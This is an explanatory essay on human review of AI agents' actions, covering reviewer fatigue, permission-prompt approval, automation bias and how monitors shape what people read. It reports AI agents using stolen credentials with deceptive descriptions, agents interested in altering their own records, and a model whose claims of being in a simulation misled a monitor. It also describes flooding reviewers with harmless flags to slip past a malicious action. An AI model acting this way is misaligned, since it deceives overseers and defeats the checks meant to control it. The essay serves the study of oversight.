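If each extra flag makes a reviewer worse at judging the next one, then sending people more flags could let more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked out when this would happen for a coding agent whose risky actions need human approval. A guard, which is a monitor that acts before the agent does, gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead automatically, and the rest go to a person. The chance that this person judges a dangerous action correctly depends on ℓ, the number of actions they have already reviewed:

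r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do with perfect reliability. Each review after that lowers their reliability by a fixed amount until it reaches a floor. Turan set the loss at 0.02 per review and the floor at 0.2, so a reviewer with a capacity of 25 is 100% reliable at the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

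A dangerous action can get through because the guard doesn't flag it for review or because a tired reviewer approves it. With a lower threshold for flagging, the guard misses fewer dangerous actions, but the reviewer has more to check and mistakenly approves more dangerous ones. Turan tried every threshold on 125 actions, many chosen to be difficult, such as a disguised command to delete files.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the reviewer sees everything |
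|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the actions, but still far more than the reviewer can handle well, since 64% of 125 is 80 actions and the reviewer starts to tire after 10 or 25. The guard is so poor at these difficult cases that an exhausted reviewer is often better than none. The model is therefore a reason to limit how many actions reviewers see, but not to limit them so far that every reviewer stays fresh.

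Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to wear the reviewer out. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions to a person, adding 50 harmless actions gives the attack a 40% chance of success. If it sends 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. With around 250, the reviewer approves the malicious action about 80% of the time under either policy.

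These results come from a simulation, not a study of people. As Turan acknowledges, the peak in safety follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. One person assigned the risk labels, and 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, whereas real traffic might contain a few dangerous actions in a million. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue, so a break or a night's sleep has no effect. The equation is most useful as a list of things to measure: how well a fresh reviewer performs, when performance starts to decline, and how far it falls.

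### How developers approve their agents' actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports something close to such a measurement. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in a test environment. The agent asks for permission before it runs commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of an ordinary one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

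The decline fits Turan's equation, but the starting point is very different. In the equation, a fresh reviewer catches everything, while Anthropic's testers missed five in six dangerous commands before they had much time to get tired. The test results call for some caution, because Anthropic was arguing for a classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers were working on someone else's code and had little to lose. The testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may also have been hastier from the start, in which case the fall from 17% to 5% overstates how much fatigue affects any one person.

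Anthropic also reports that its users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. A high approval rate isn't enough evidence for that, because if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The planted command is much better evidence because the right answer is known.

Surveys this year suggest that developers are aware of the habit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said that they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that constant clicking cancels out the time an agent is supposed to save.

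Developers who review code carefully do not seem to be much more careful when approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how often they approved each of seven kinds of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. These percentages are high partly because one kind out of seven was enough to count. For any single kind, the share was between 21% and 36%. Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may hear about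 more incidents, but the gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Both surveys rely on volunteers' self-reports, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in mid-2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. The users rarely watched an agent while it worked. Instead of reading its output closely afterwards, they skimmed it, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and assumed that the agent had followed the plan they had approved. These shortcuts made sense for the small tasks people gave agents in 2025, but they are riskier now that an agent may work unattended for hours.

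Some approval prompts don't give even an alert reader enough information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports fall under both). A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports mostly record things that went wrong, so they show how approval fails but not how often.

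A professional review team should have advantages over all these developers, because reading flags is its main job, it has no deadline for the agent's task, and a monitor has already filtered its queue. The developers' results are best taken as a warning about what happens to review when nearly everything is harmless and each check delays the reviewer's own work.

### Batching, rotation, risk tiers and load limits

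Batching means making one decision about several items. Some agents ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step, and Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. People evidently engage more with plans, though they may also reject plans for being unhelpful rather than dangerous. An agent can also depart from an approved plan.

A review team could instead batch flags that have the same cause. If 600 of the sensitive monitor's 1,000 false flags come from one harmless backup script, a reviewer can read ten of those and close the rest. That leaves time to read 90 of the other 409 flags, and the team's catch rate rises from 6% to 14%. The risk is that the group is less uniform than it looks, because sabotage that resembled the backup script would be closed unread.

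*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists remedies for the prevalence effect that Wolfe's group tested, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one of seven manipulations increased detection, and it also increased false alarms. It placed short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among the long stretches in which targets were rare. A review team has too few real cases to create such bursts, so it would have to use seeded tests.

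Rotation has better support from vigilance research. In addition to Mackworth's half-hour break, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in vigilance. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating the people who oversee AI agents and training them to recognise fatigue. However, rotation can only bring people back to their fresh level. If Anthropic's testers had changed places after every few prompts, they might have caught 17% of the dangerous commands instead of 13.6%. A fresh reviewer also encounters problems just as rarely as a tired one, and doesn't remember the unusual transcript that a colleague read an hour ago.

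Risk tiers reserve human attention for the actions that could do the most harm. Developers already do this to some extent. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of developers gave closer scrutiny to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. It is less clear whether formal tiers make people safer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

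Participants who were asked to approve each action saw 18 prompts and blocked 60% of the overreaching actions. A second group saw only the ten prompts that a model flagged as needing a decision, and blocked 54%. A third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence. They saw 10.9 prompts on average and blocked 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, but when they were prompted about an overreaching action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. People who saw every prompt approved the same actions 40% of the time.

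Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions in the study. It took only about 11 minutes, so it provides little evidence about fatigue, and some of the people who wrote rules joined after random assignment had ended. Still, the result weakens the assumption that people will give risky requests the attention they save on routine ones. Setting the rules may have made people feel that they had already done the checking.

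Tiers also require agreement about what is risky. When Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in each of three reviewer roles, the pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe and the cautious one called 45 safe. Real experts might agree more or less than these roles did.

Reviewers' load falls most when they aren't asked at all. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that a sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent can do little harm, cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. A sandbox works only if someone configures its boundary correctly. In May 2026, the same paper described screening by risk as the only approach that promised both low fatigue and high security, but said no product had adopted it. Anthropic's auto mode, which became the default on several plans in August, is close to this approach.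 A classifier checks each action, lets the safe ones proceed and blocks the rest.

In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, improvements to the classifier reduced the share of synthetic attacks it missed from 12% to 7%. Anthropic's announcement gives no matching false alarm rate, so readers can't work out the precision of its blocks. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to decide when the session is at its most unusual, which helps only if they realise that these prompts differ from the hundreds before them.

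A load limit caps how much each person reviews. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists, among the failures to plan for, oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene. But none of the studies above gives a safe number of transcripts per day. Turan's capacities of 10, 25 and 50 are assumptions, and Anthropic's testers performed poorly from the start. A team could estimate its own limit by comparing how many seeded items it catches early and late in a shift, then set the monitor's threshold to keep the queue within that limit.

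The team must also decide what happens to flags above the limit. If the flagged runs continue unreviewed, an attacker can hide a dangerous run behind a flood of harmless flags. Pausing the agents until someone has read the flags prevents this, but a flood then stops the company's work. A company with a deadline will be tempted to raise the limit when this happens.

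## What happens when a machine chooses what people read

Whatever limit a team sets on its queue, the monitor determines which transcripts people see, and it often supplies a score or summary before they start reading. Reviewers can then make three kinds of mistakes. They can accept a wrong flag and stop an agent that was doing nothing dangerous. They can assume a dangerous run is harmless because the monitor did not flag it. They can also believe a misleading machine-written summary of a transcript.

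When a monitor flags a harmless transcript, the mistake tends to come to light because the engineer whose agent has stopped will complain. A wrong summary is harder to spot, but anyone with doubts can compare it with the transcript on file. When the monitor fails to flag a dangerous transcript, nobody has a reason to look at it. The sensitive monitor in the earlier example scans a million transcripts, ten of them dangerous, and misses one. That one is among 998,991 unflagged transcripts, and a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. The team will probably learn of the mistake only when something goes wrong, and may not learn of it even then if the sabotage is subtle.

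The absence of a flag can also mislead a reviewer within a transcript they open. If the monitor highlights three suspicious steps out of 400, the other 397 look as though they have already been checked. Nearly all the experimental evidence concerns this milder situation, because researchers can only measure what people overlook in material they were asked to examine.

### Wrong flags and the grading experiment

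In spring 2026 there was little direct evidence on whether professionals correct a machine's mistakes less readily than a colleague's. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this on 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with five answers, a list showing which answers were right, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The work had either four right answers, which made the fair grade 8 and the suggestion too harsh, or one, which made the fair grade 2 and the suggestion too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI grader, then asked for the teacher's own grade.

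When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.58 points from the fair grade on average, about 14% further than the 1.38 points for those who thought it came from a colleague. The researchers' 22% figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. When the suggestion was too lenient, the averages were 1.81 points for an AI and 1.93 for a colleague, a difference that could easily be chance.

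The AI label may matter less than seeing a suggested grade at all. The harsh suggestion was three points too low, and teachers who thought it came from a colleague corrected only a little over half of that error, even though the right answers were marked for them. No group graded the work without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from anchoring on the suggested 5 and how much came from teachers' own ideas about grading.

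In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes the asymmetry to people taking strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The teachers' answers only partly support this. They rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, though by a smaller margin when it was harsh, and they gave these ratings after grading the work. The effect was clearest among younger teachers, more highly educated teachers and those more confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

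A harsh grade for a student resembles a flag on an agent, since each stands unless somebody overturns it. If the result also holds for flags, reviewers will uphold some wrong ones because a machine raised them. This is probably a minor problem for a team when less than 1% of its queue is dangerous. Its reviewers dismiss almost everything they read, so they are more likely to get into the habit of dismissing flags too readily.

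### Wrong silences in breast screening

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the machine misses something. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without help. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas, while a camera tracked their eyes. The full results appeared in the journal *Radiology* in July.

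The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool failed to detect. The readers caught a median of 71% of these on their own, but only 39% with the tool. The set also contained 14 healthy cases in which the tool marked something suspicious. The readers did better on these with the tool, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy case in which the tool displayed three false marks. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked that case on their own, but only two did so with the tool.

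These figures could mean that experts resist a machine's false alarms but trust it when it flags nothing, which is the usual interpretation, or that the readers simply became less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round. The second explanation also fits because such a shift would lower both the share of cancers they caught and the share of healthy women they flagged. Every reader used the tool in the second round, so the study can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of reading the cases again. The eye tracking favours the usual interpretation, because readers looked at fewer spots per second in the cancers that the tool missed (0.44, down from 0.47), but that 6% drop is small beside a 32-point fall in detection.

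The size of the fall is also not a reliable guide to what would happen in clinics. Nearly a quarter of the test cases were cancers that the tool had missed, and Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had limited experience with AI and used only one company's product.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how a good record can make an AI's later mistakes more damaging. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI, which was right on the first ten, to win their trust, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 80% of the time when the AI was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

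Reviewers come to trust a monitor in the same way, and more thoroughly. In the example above, the monitor is right about all but one of the 998,991 transcripts it doesn't flag. A reviewer could check those transcripts for years without finding a reason to doubt it. Errors also have worse consequences than in breast screening, where the reader still looked at every image and caught 39% of the cancers that the tool missed. If nobody opens unflagged transcripts, the team catches none of the dangerous ones among them.

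People may still do better with the machine than without it. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports on a study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists. With AI, the generalists detected cancer at close to the specialists' rate. A tool that is usually right can improve overall performance while making its few misses harder for anyone to catch.

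### Israeli intelligence before October 2023

Major General Roni Numa, a former head of the Israeli army's Central Command, has criticised Israeli intelligence for relying too heavily on technology before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Part of this criticism is publicly documented. Israel had built a barrier around Gaza with cameras, sensors and remotely operated guns, and Hamas disabled some of that equipment at the start of the attack. *The New York Times* reported in late 2023 that Israel's signals intelligence unit had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' handheld radios a year earlier because it considered the work a waste of effort.

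Other facts fit the criticism less well. The same newspaper reported that Israeli officers had obtained Hamas's written plan for such an attack more than a year in advance, and that an analyst had warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise resembled the plan. People read these signs and dismissed them, so machines had not kept the signs from them. People also decided to stop monitoring the radios. The public evidence therefore supports the view that Israel trusted its barrier and sensors too much, but it does not establish that analysts deferred to software when they judged what Hamas intended. The records that might show how automated sorting affected their reading remain secret.

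The case does illustrate how a failure to warn can begin at collection. A quiet sensor is reassuring only if it would have signalled a real threat, and an organisation that has given up its other sources cannot check whether it would have.

### Why people trust machines both too much and too little

There is good evidence that people rely on machines too little, although the studies so far suggest that they rely on them too heavily. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid 1,501 Americans to each judge whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could look things up. The estimates were calibrated, so about 80% of the statements the AI rated at 80% were true.

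V(x) is the chance that a person who has seen the AI's estimate, x, classifies the statement correctly. Someone who always sided with the AI would be correct with probability x when x is above 50%, and 1 − x when x is below 50%.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of people who saw it, V(x) | Accuracy of always siding with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
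| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People added a lot when the AI was unsure. When its estimate was below about 33% or above about 69%, they would have done better to copy it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to overconfidence, as participants gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but overrated their own information. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true.

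The same participants also put in less effort when the AI's rating was more certain. They spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. The two tendencies are compatible because one concerns how hard people look and the other concerns how much they believe what they find. A reviewer may skim a transcript because the monitor gave it a low score, and then trust the resulting impression too much.

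Professionals make a related mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. When a radiologist and an AI study the same image, a shadow that misleads one may also mislead the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The same is true when a reviewer and a monitor read the same transcript.

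How a study chooses its cases also affects which kind of mistake it finds. Suppose a reviewer agrees with the monitor 80% of the time but can't tell when it is right. The reviewer will follow the monitor in 80% of the cases it gets wrong, which looks like over-reliance, and reject it in 20% of the cases it gets right, which looks like under-reliance. The headline results from mammography come from cases that the AI got wrong, where people can only trust it too much. The fact-checking experiment averaged over good and bad estimates, and found that people trusted the estimates too little.

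People also don't always defer to a machine more than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either an AI or a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. The Greek teachers showed the opposite pattern with harsh grades. Telling reviewers to trust the monitor more, or to trust it less, will therefore mostly replace one kind of error with the other. They need help telling which of its outputs are wrong.

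### When a machine writes the summary

The largest published attempt to understand an AI incident depended on AI-written summaries. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Two of the investigators work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

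The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and a million of them is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading. Even at an average of a million tokens per transcript, one person would have needed more than 30 working years to read them all. So they gave most of the reading to agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. The investigators checked what they could by hand. This approach cost about $400,000 in computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could check carefully in the time they had.

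The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Some results also depended heavily on how the investigators worded the question. A classifier using a strict definition found that about 20% of the agents under study were clearly interested in altering their own records, while earlier estimates using looser criteria had put the share at around 50%.

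METR was also concerned that the analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look innocent. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to check, it replied that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the attacking agent had approval from the other agents in the attack.

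A human investigator can also become too sympathetic to a subject, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the further disadvantage that about 5% of the agents it was analysing in the incident ran on the same model. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but acknowledged that it might not have noticed a lie. METR thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, although nobody could have done the work by hand in six days.

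Some evidence from another field suggests that it matters who directs such work. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports that result for teams checking whether published social science could be reproduced. People could finish that task without AI, unlike the task METR's investigators had.

### A monitor that believed the model's account

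Anthropic found a similar weakness in one of its own monitors. It had investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Anthropic was most worried by the case of Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was not.

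Anthropic tested whether its current monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. An offline monitor, which reads the transcript after the event, including the model's written reasoning, would have caught two of them. It would have missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and the actions did no real harm. Monitors that check actions as they happen, and can block them, caught the behaviour reliably.

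Anthropic had made much the same mistake in July, when it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, largely because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. By then it had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model more readily admitted possible harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

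The misleading impression may have come from the text that preceded the command outputs. In a further test, Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each command without that text. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the output came from a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. The comparison is imperfect because the copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access, which gave Mythos 5 a reason to expect a simulation. Still, the monitor accepted the model's interpretation of the output even though it had read the output itself.

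### What warnings achieve, and what EU law asks for

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the machine can be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this with an invented medical task. Participants sorted pictures of tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave a recommendation for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same narrow majority of one colour. The table shows how often participants got those ten wrong.

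| Warning | Participants in the experiment | Errors without a warning | Errors with the warning | Errors without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 175 | 29% | 13% | Not tested |
| AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 198 | 30% | 17% | Not tested |
| The same general warning, in a repeat experiment | 243 | 35% | 32% | 4% |

The first two experiments look encouraging, but in the third the warning made almost no difference while people were using the AI, and both groups did far worse than people who worked alone. Another group in the first experiment read the same information put positively, that 80% of the recommendations were correct. This group had a 20% error rate, between those of the other two groups, but the difference between the positive and negative wordings was not statistically significant.

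Participants then classified more samples with the AI switched off. In the third experiment, those who had used the AI without a warning still misclassified 24% of the type of sample it had got wrong, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that warnings help stop people from picking up an AI's biases. The second experiment supports this conclusion better than the third, in which the difference between 24% and 15% was not statistically significant.

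Most participants knew the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who used it noticed errors. They put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 17%, but knowing the overall rate does not enable a person to recognize the particular cases in which a machine is wrong.

This matters for the European Union's AI Act because the law requires awareness. Under Article 14, companies that supply high-risk AI systems must design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much (automation bias). Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Vicente and Matute point out that the law does not define adequate supervision. A supplier could arguably satisfy the part about automation bias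 with a warning like the one in the third experiment.

The duty does not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which EU negotiators agreed in 2026, move that date to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A company's monitor for its own coding agents would probably not count as high-risk, so the provision is useful to AI oversight teams mainly as a model.

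### Changing what reviewers see and decide

Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's output. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. The advice is sensible, but it is one doctor's opinion, and none of the experiments above directly compared reading the scan first with seeing the AI's output first.

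This advice is also harder to follow with transcripts than with mammograms. A radiologist can form a view of an image in about half a minute, but a reviewer can't read a transcript of several million tokens without a machine to point out the relevant parts. And if the queue contains only flagged items, reviewers already know that the monitor flagged whatever they are reading. A team could still show the reviewer only the actions that triggered the flag and ask for a written verdict before revealing the monitor's score and explanation. Pesapane also suggests noting every disagreement with the AI. After a few months, those notes would show how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the monitor's output, and whether they are right to.

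Showing raw evidence means giving the reviewer the commands and their results instead of a description of them. In METR's example, the stolen credentials and the false description would have alarmed most readers, but the summary was not alarming. An explanation from the machine can't replace the raw evidence, because it is also machine output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on an experiment with heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which parts of an image influenced the AI. The heatmaps cut the rate at which junior readers followed manipulated results from 42% to 20%, but about one in five manipulated cases still misled readers overall.

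METR's investigators found that short extracts of raw evidence were hard to interpret without a lot of the surrounding text, whereas Anthropic's model judged the evidence better without it. The context a reviewer needs is mostly factual, such as what the task allowed, which systems the agent could reach and who owned them. A developer can take these facts from its own records and withhold the agent's opinion about them until the reviewer has formed one.

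The same argument supports using a monitor that sees an agent's actions but not its justification. Such a monitor could not have read Mythos 5's claims about a simulation. But written reasoning is often the best evidence of what an agent was trying to do, and some agents openly state that they are breaking a rule. Removing the reasoning from every monitor would lose that evidence. It seems better to run one monitor with the reasoning and one without, and to have reviewers check the transcripts on which they disagree. This takes more of reviewers' time. If each monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of a million harmless transcripts, and they rarely flag the same ones, the queue grows from 1,000 false flags to nearly 2,000. A team already at its limit would have to make both monitors flag fewer transcripts. The monitors may also share blind spots unrelated to the reasoning, particularly if the same model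 runs both.

The last remedy is to let the machine decide the cases where its confidence is high and leave the rest to people. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in the second stage of their fact-checking experiment.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without the AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI on confident cases, people without its estimate on the rest | 74.7% |
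| The AI on confident cases, people with its estimate on the rest | 74.9% |

Dividing the work between people and the AI was more accurate than leaving it all to either one. Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates on the rest improved accuracy very little, which supports letting people judge those cases independently. The advantage of dividing the work may not last. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, and the researchers calculate that with GPT-5.6 Sol the best division of labour would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

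Accuracy is a poor goal when danger is rare, because a monitor that clears every transcript will almost always be right. A better rule compares costs. Let p be the probability that a transcript is dangerous, h the chance that a reviewer recognises the danger, M the cost of missing it and R the cost of reading. A transcript is worth reading when

p × h × M > R

If catching one dangerous transcript is worth the effort of 10,000 reviews, and reviewers recognise 70% of the dangerous transcripts they read, the machine should clear a transcript without review only when the probability that it is dangerous is below one in 7,000. A score of "99% likely to be harmless" still leaves a one in 100 chance of danger, which is far too high, although the same score would have been good enough in the fact-checking experiment.

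The rule also requires probabilities that are accurate at that level, which are difficult to verify. To check that transcripts with a score of one in 7,000 are dangerous that often, a team would need tens of thousands of them, each already known to be dangerous or harmless. The check would still cover only the kinds of danger found in those transcripts. Mythos 5's transcript would have passed as a confident case, because the monitor had accepted an explanation that made it look harmless.

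## How a first explanation shapes the reading of later evidence

Human analysts also accept explanations that make a danger look harmless, and they often hold on to those explanations after new evidence contradicts them. Psychologists have identified several separate mechanisms behind this. They often operate together, but a precaution against one may not prevent another.

### Anchoring, confirmation bias and belief perseverance

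Anchoring, in its narrow sense, pulls an estimate towards a starting value, even an irrelevant one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic demonstration in 1974. Participants watched a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

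Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to give it more weight than evidence against the belief. In 1989 Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner tested for it in US Army intelligence analysts. Each analyst estimated where an enemy would attack and then assessed a series of new reports. The analysts gave more weight to reports that supported their own estimate and tended to grow more confident, whichever estimate they had started with.

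People show belief perseverance when they keep a belief after learning that its original basis was false. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, gave them scores unrelated to their answers, and later told them so. Students given high scores still rated their own ability higher than students given low scores rated theirs. In a second experiment, the effect mostly disappeared when the researchers also explained belief perseverance to the students.

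A reviewer of AI transcripts could make all of these errors. A monitor's score of 12 out of 100 may anchor the reviewer's own rating. A reviewer who suspects a software bug may search the transcript for error messages and skip the rest. Even if a colleague mentions that engineers fixed that bug last month, the reviewer may still blame it for what happened in the run. Hiding the score would help only with the anchoring. Writers on intelligence often call all of these errors "anchoring", because historical records rarely show which one occurred.

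### The Conception of 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had watched both armies gather, but it relied on a theory, later known as the Conception. Under this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and neutralise the Israeli air force, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Egypt did not yet have the aircraft, so the theory implied that neither country would attack.

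The theory had been good. It reflected what Egyptian leaders had thought, and it had seemed to pass a test in May 1973, when other officials feared a war that did not come. But in late 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had decided on a limited war to cross the Suez Canal, and anti-aircraft missiles near the canal would give enough protection for that. The first premise was therefore about a year out of date when Egypt attacked.

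| Sign | Explanation that fitted the Conception |
|---|---|
| On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan warned that Syrian forces were in position to attack. | Syria would not fight without Egypt. |
| Syria massed troops opposite the Golan Heights. | Syria feared an Israeli attack after losing a dozen aircraft in an air battle on 13 September. |
| Egypt massed troops along the canal. | Egypt was holding an exercise. |
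| The Soviet Union evacuated its advisers' families from Egypt and Syria on 4 and 5 October. | The Soviets had quarrelled with the Arabs, or feared an Israeli attack. |

Each explanation was plausible. A sign should change an analyst's mind only to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than under another. Massed troops are about as likely before a large exercise as before an attack, so the Egyptian build-up could not settle the question. The evacuation was much better evidence, because an exercise is no reason to send families home in a hurry. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is meant to make analysts compare explanations this way for every item of evidence.

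Israel set up a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of its Supreme Court. In its first report, in April 1974, the commission found that military intelligence had received plenty of warning signs and misjudged them because it held stubbornly to the Conception. The commission accepted that the premise about Egypt might have been right when analysts adopted it, but blamed them for not re-examining it as circumstances changed. It also criticised the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, for assuring the army that he could give enough warning to call up the reserves. The commission recommended removing Zeira and the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, but did not hold the prime minister or the defence minister responsible.

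The criticism that analysts failed to re-examine a premise is less open to hindsight bias than the criticism that they missed the signs. A reviewer can ask when an analyst last checked a premise, and what new information has arrived since, without knowing the outcome.

### The belief that Hamas was deterred

The Conception became a standard lesson for Israeli analysts. *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) reports that senior defence officials marked the war's fiftieth anniversary by saying that the intelligence services had fundamentally changed how they worked and thought. Hamas attacked soon afterwards, on 7 October 2023.

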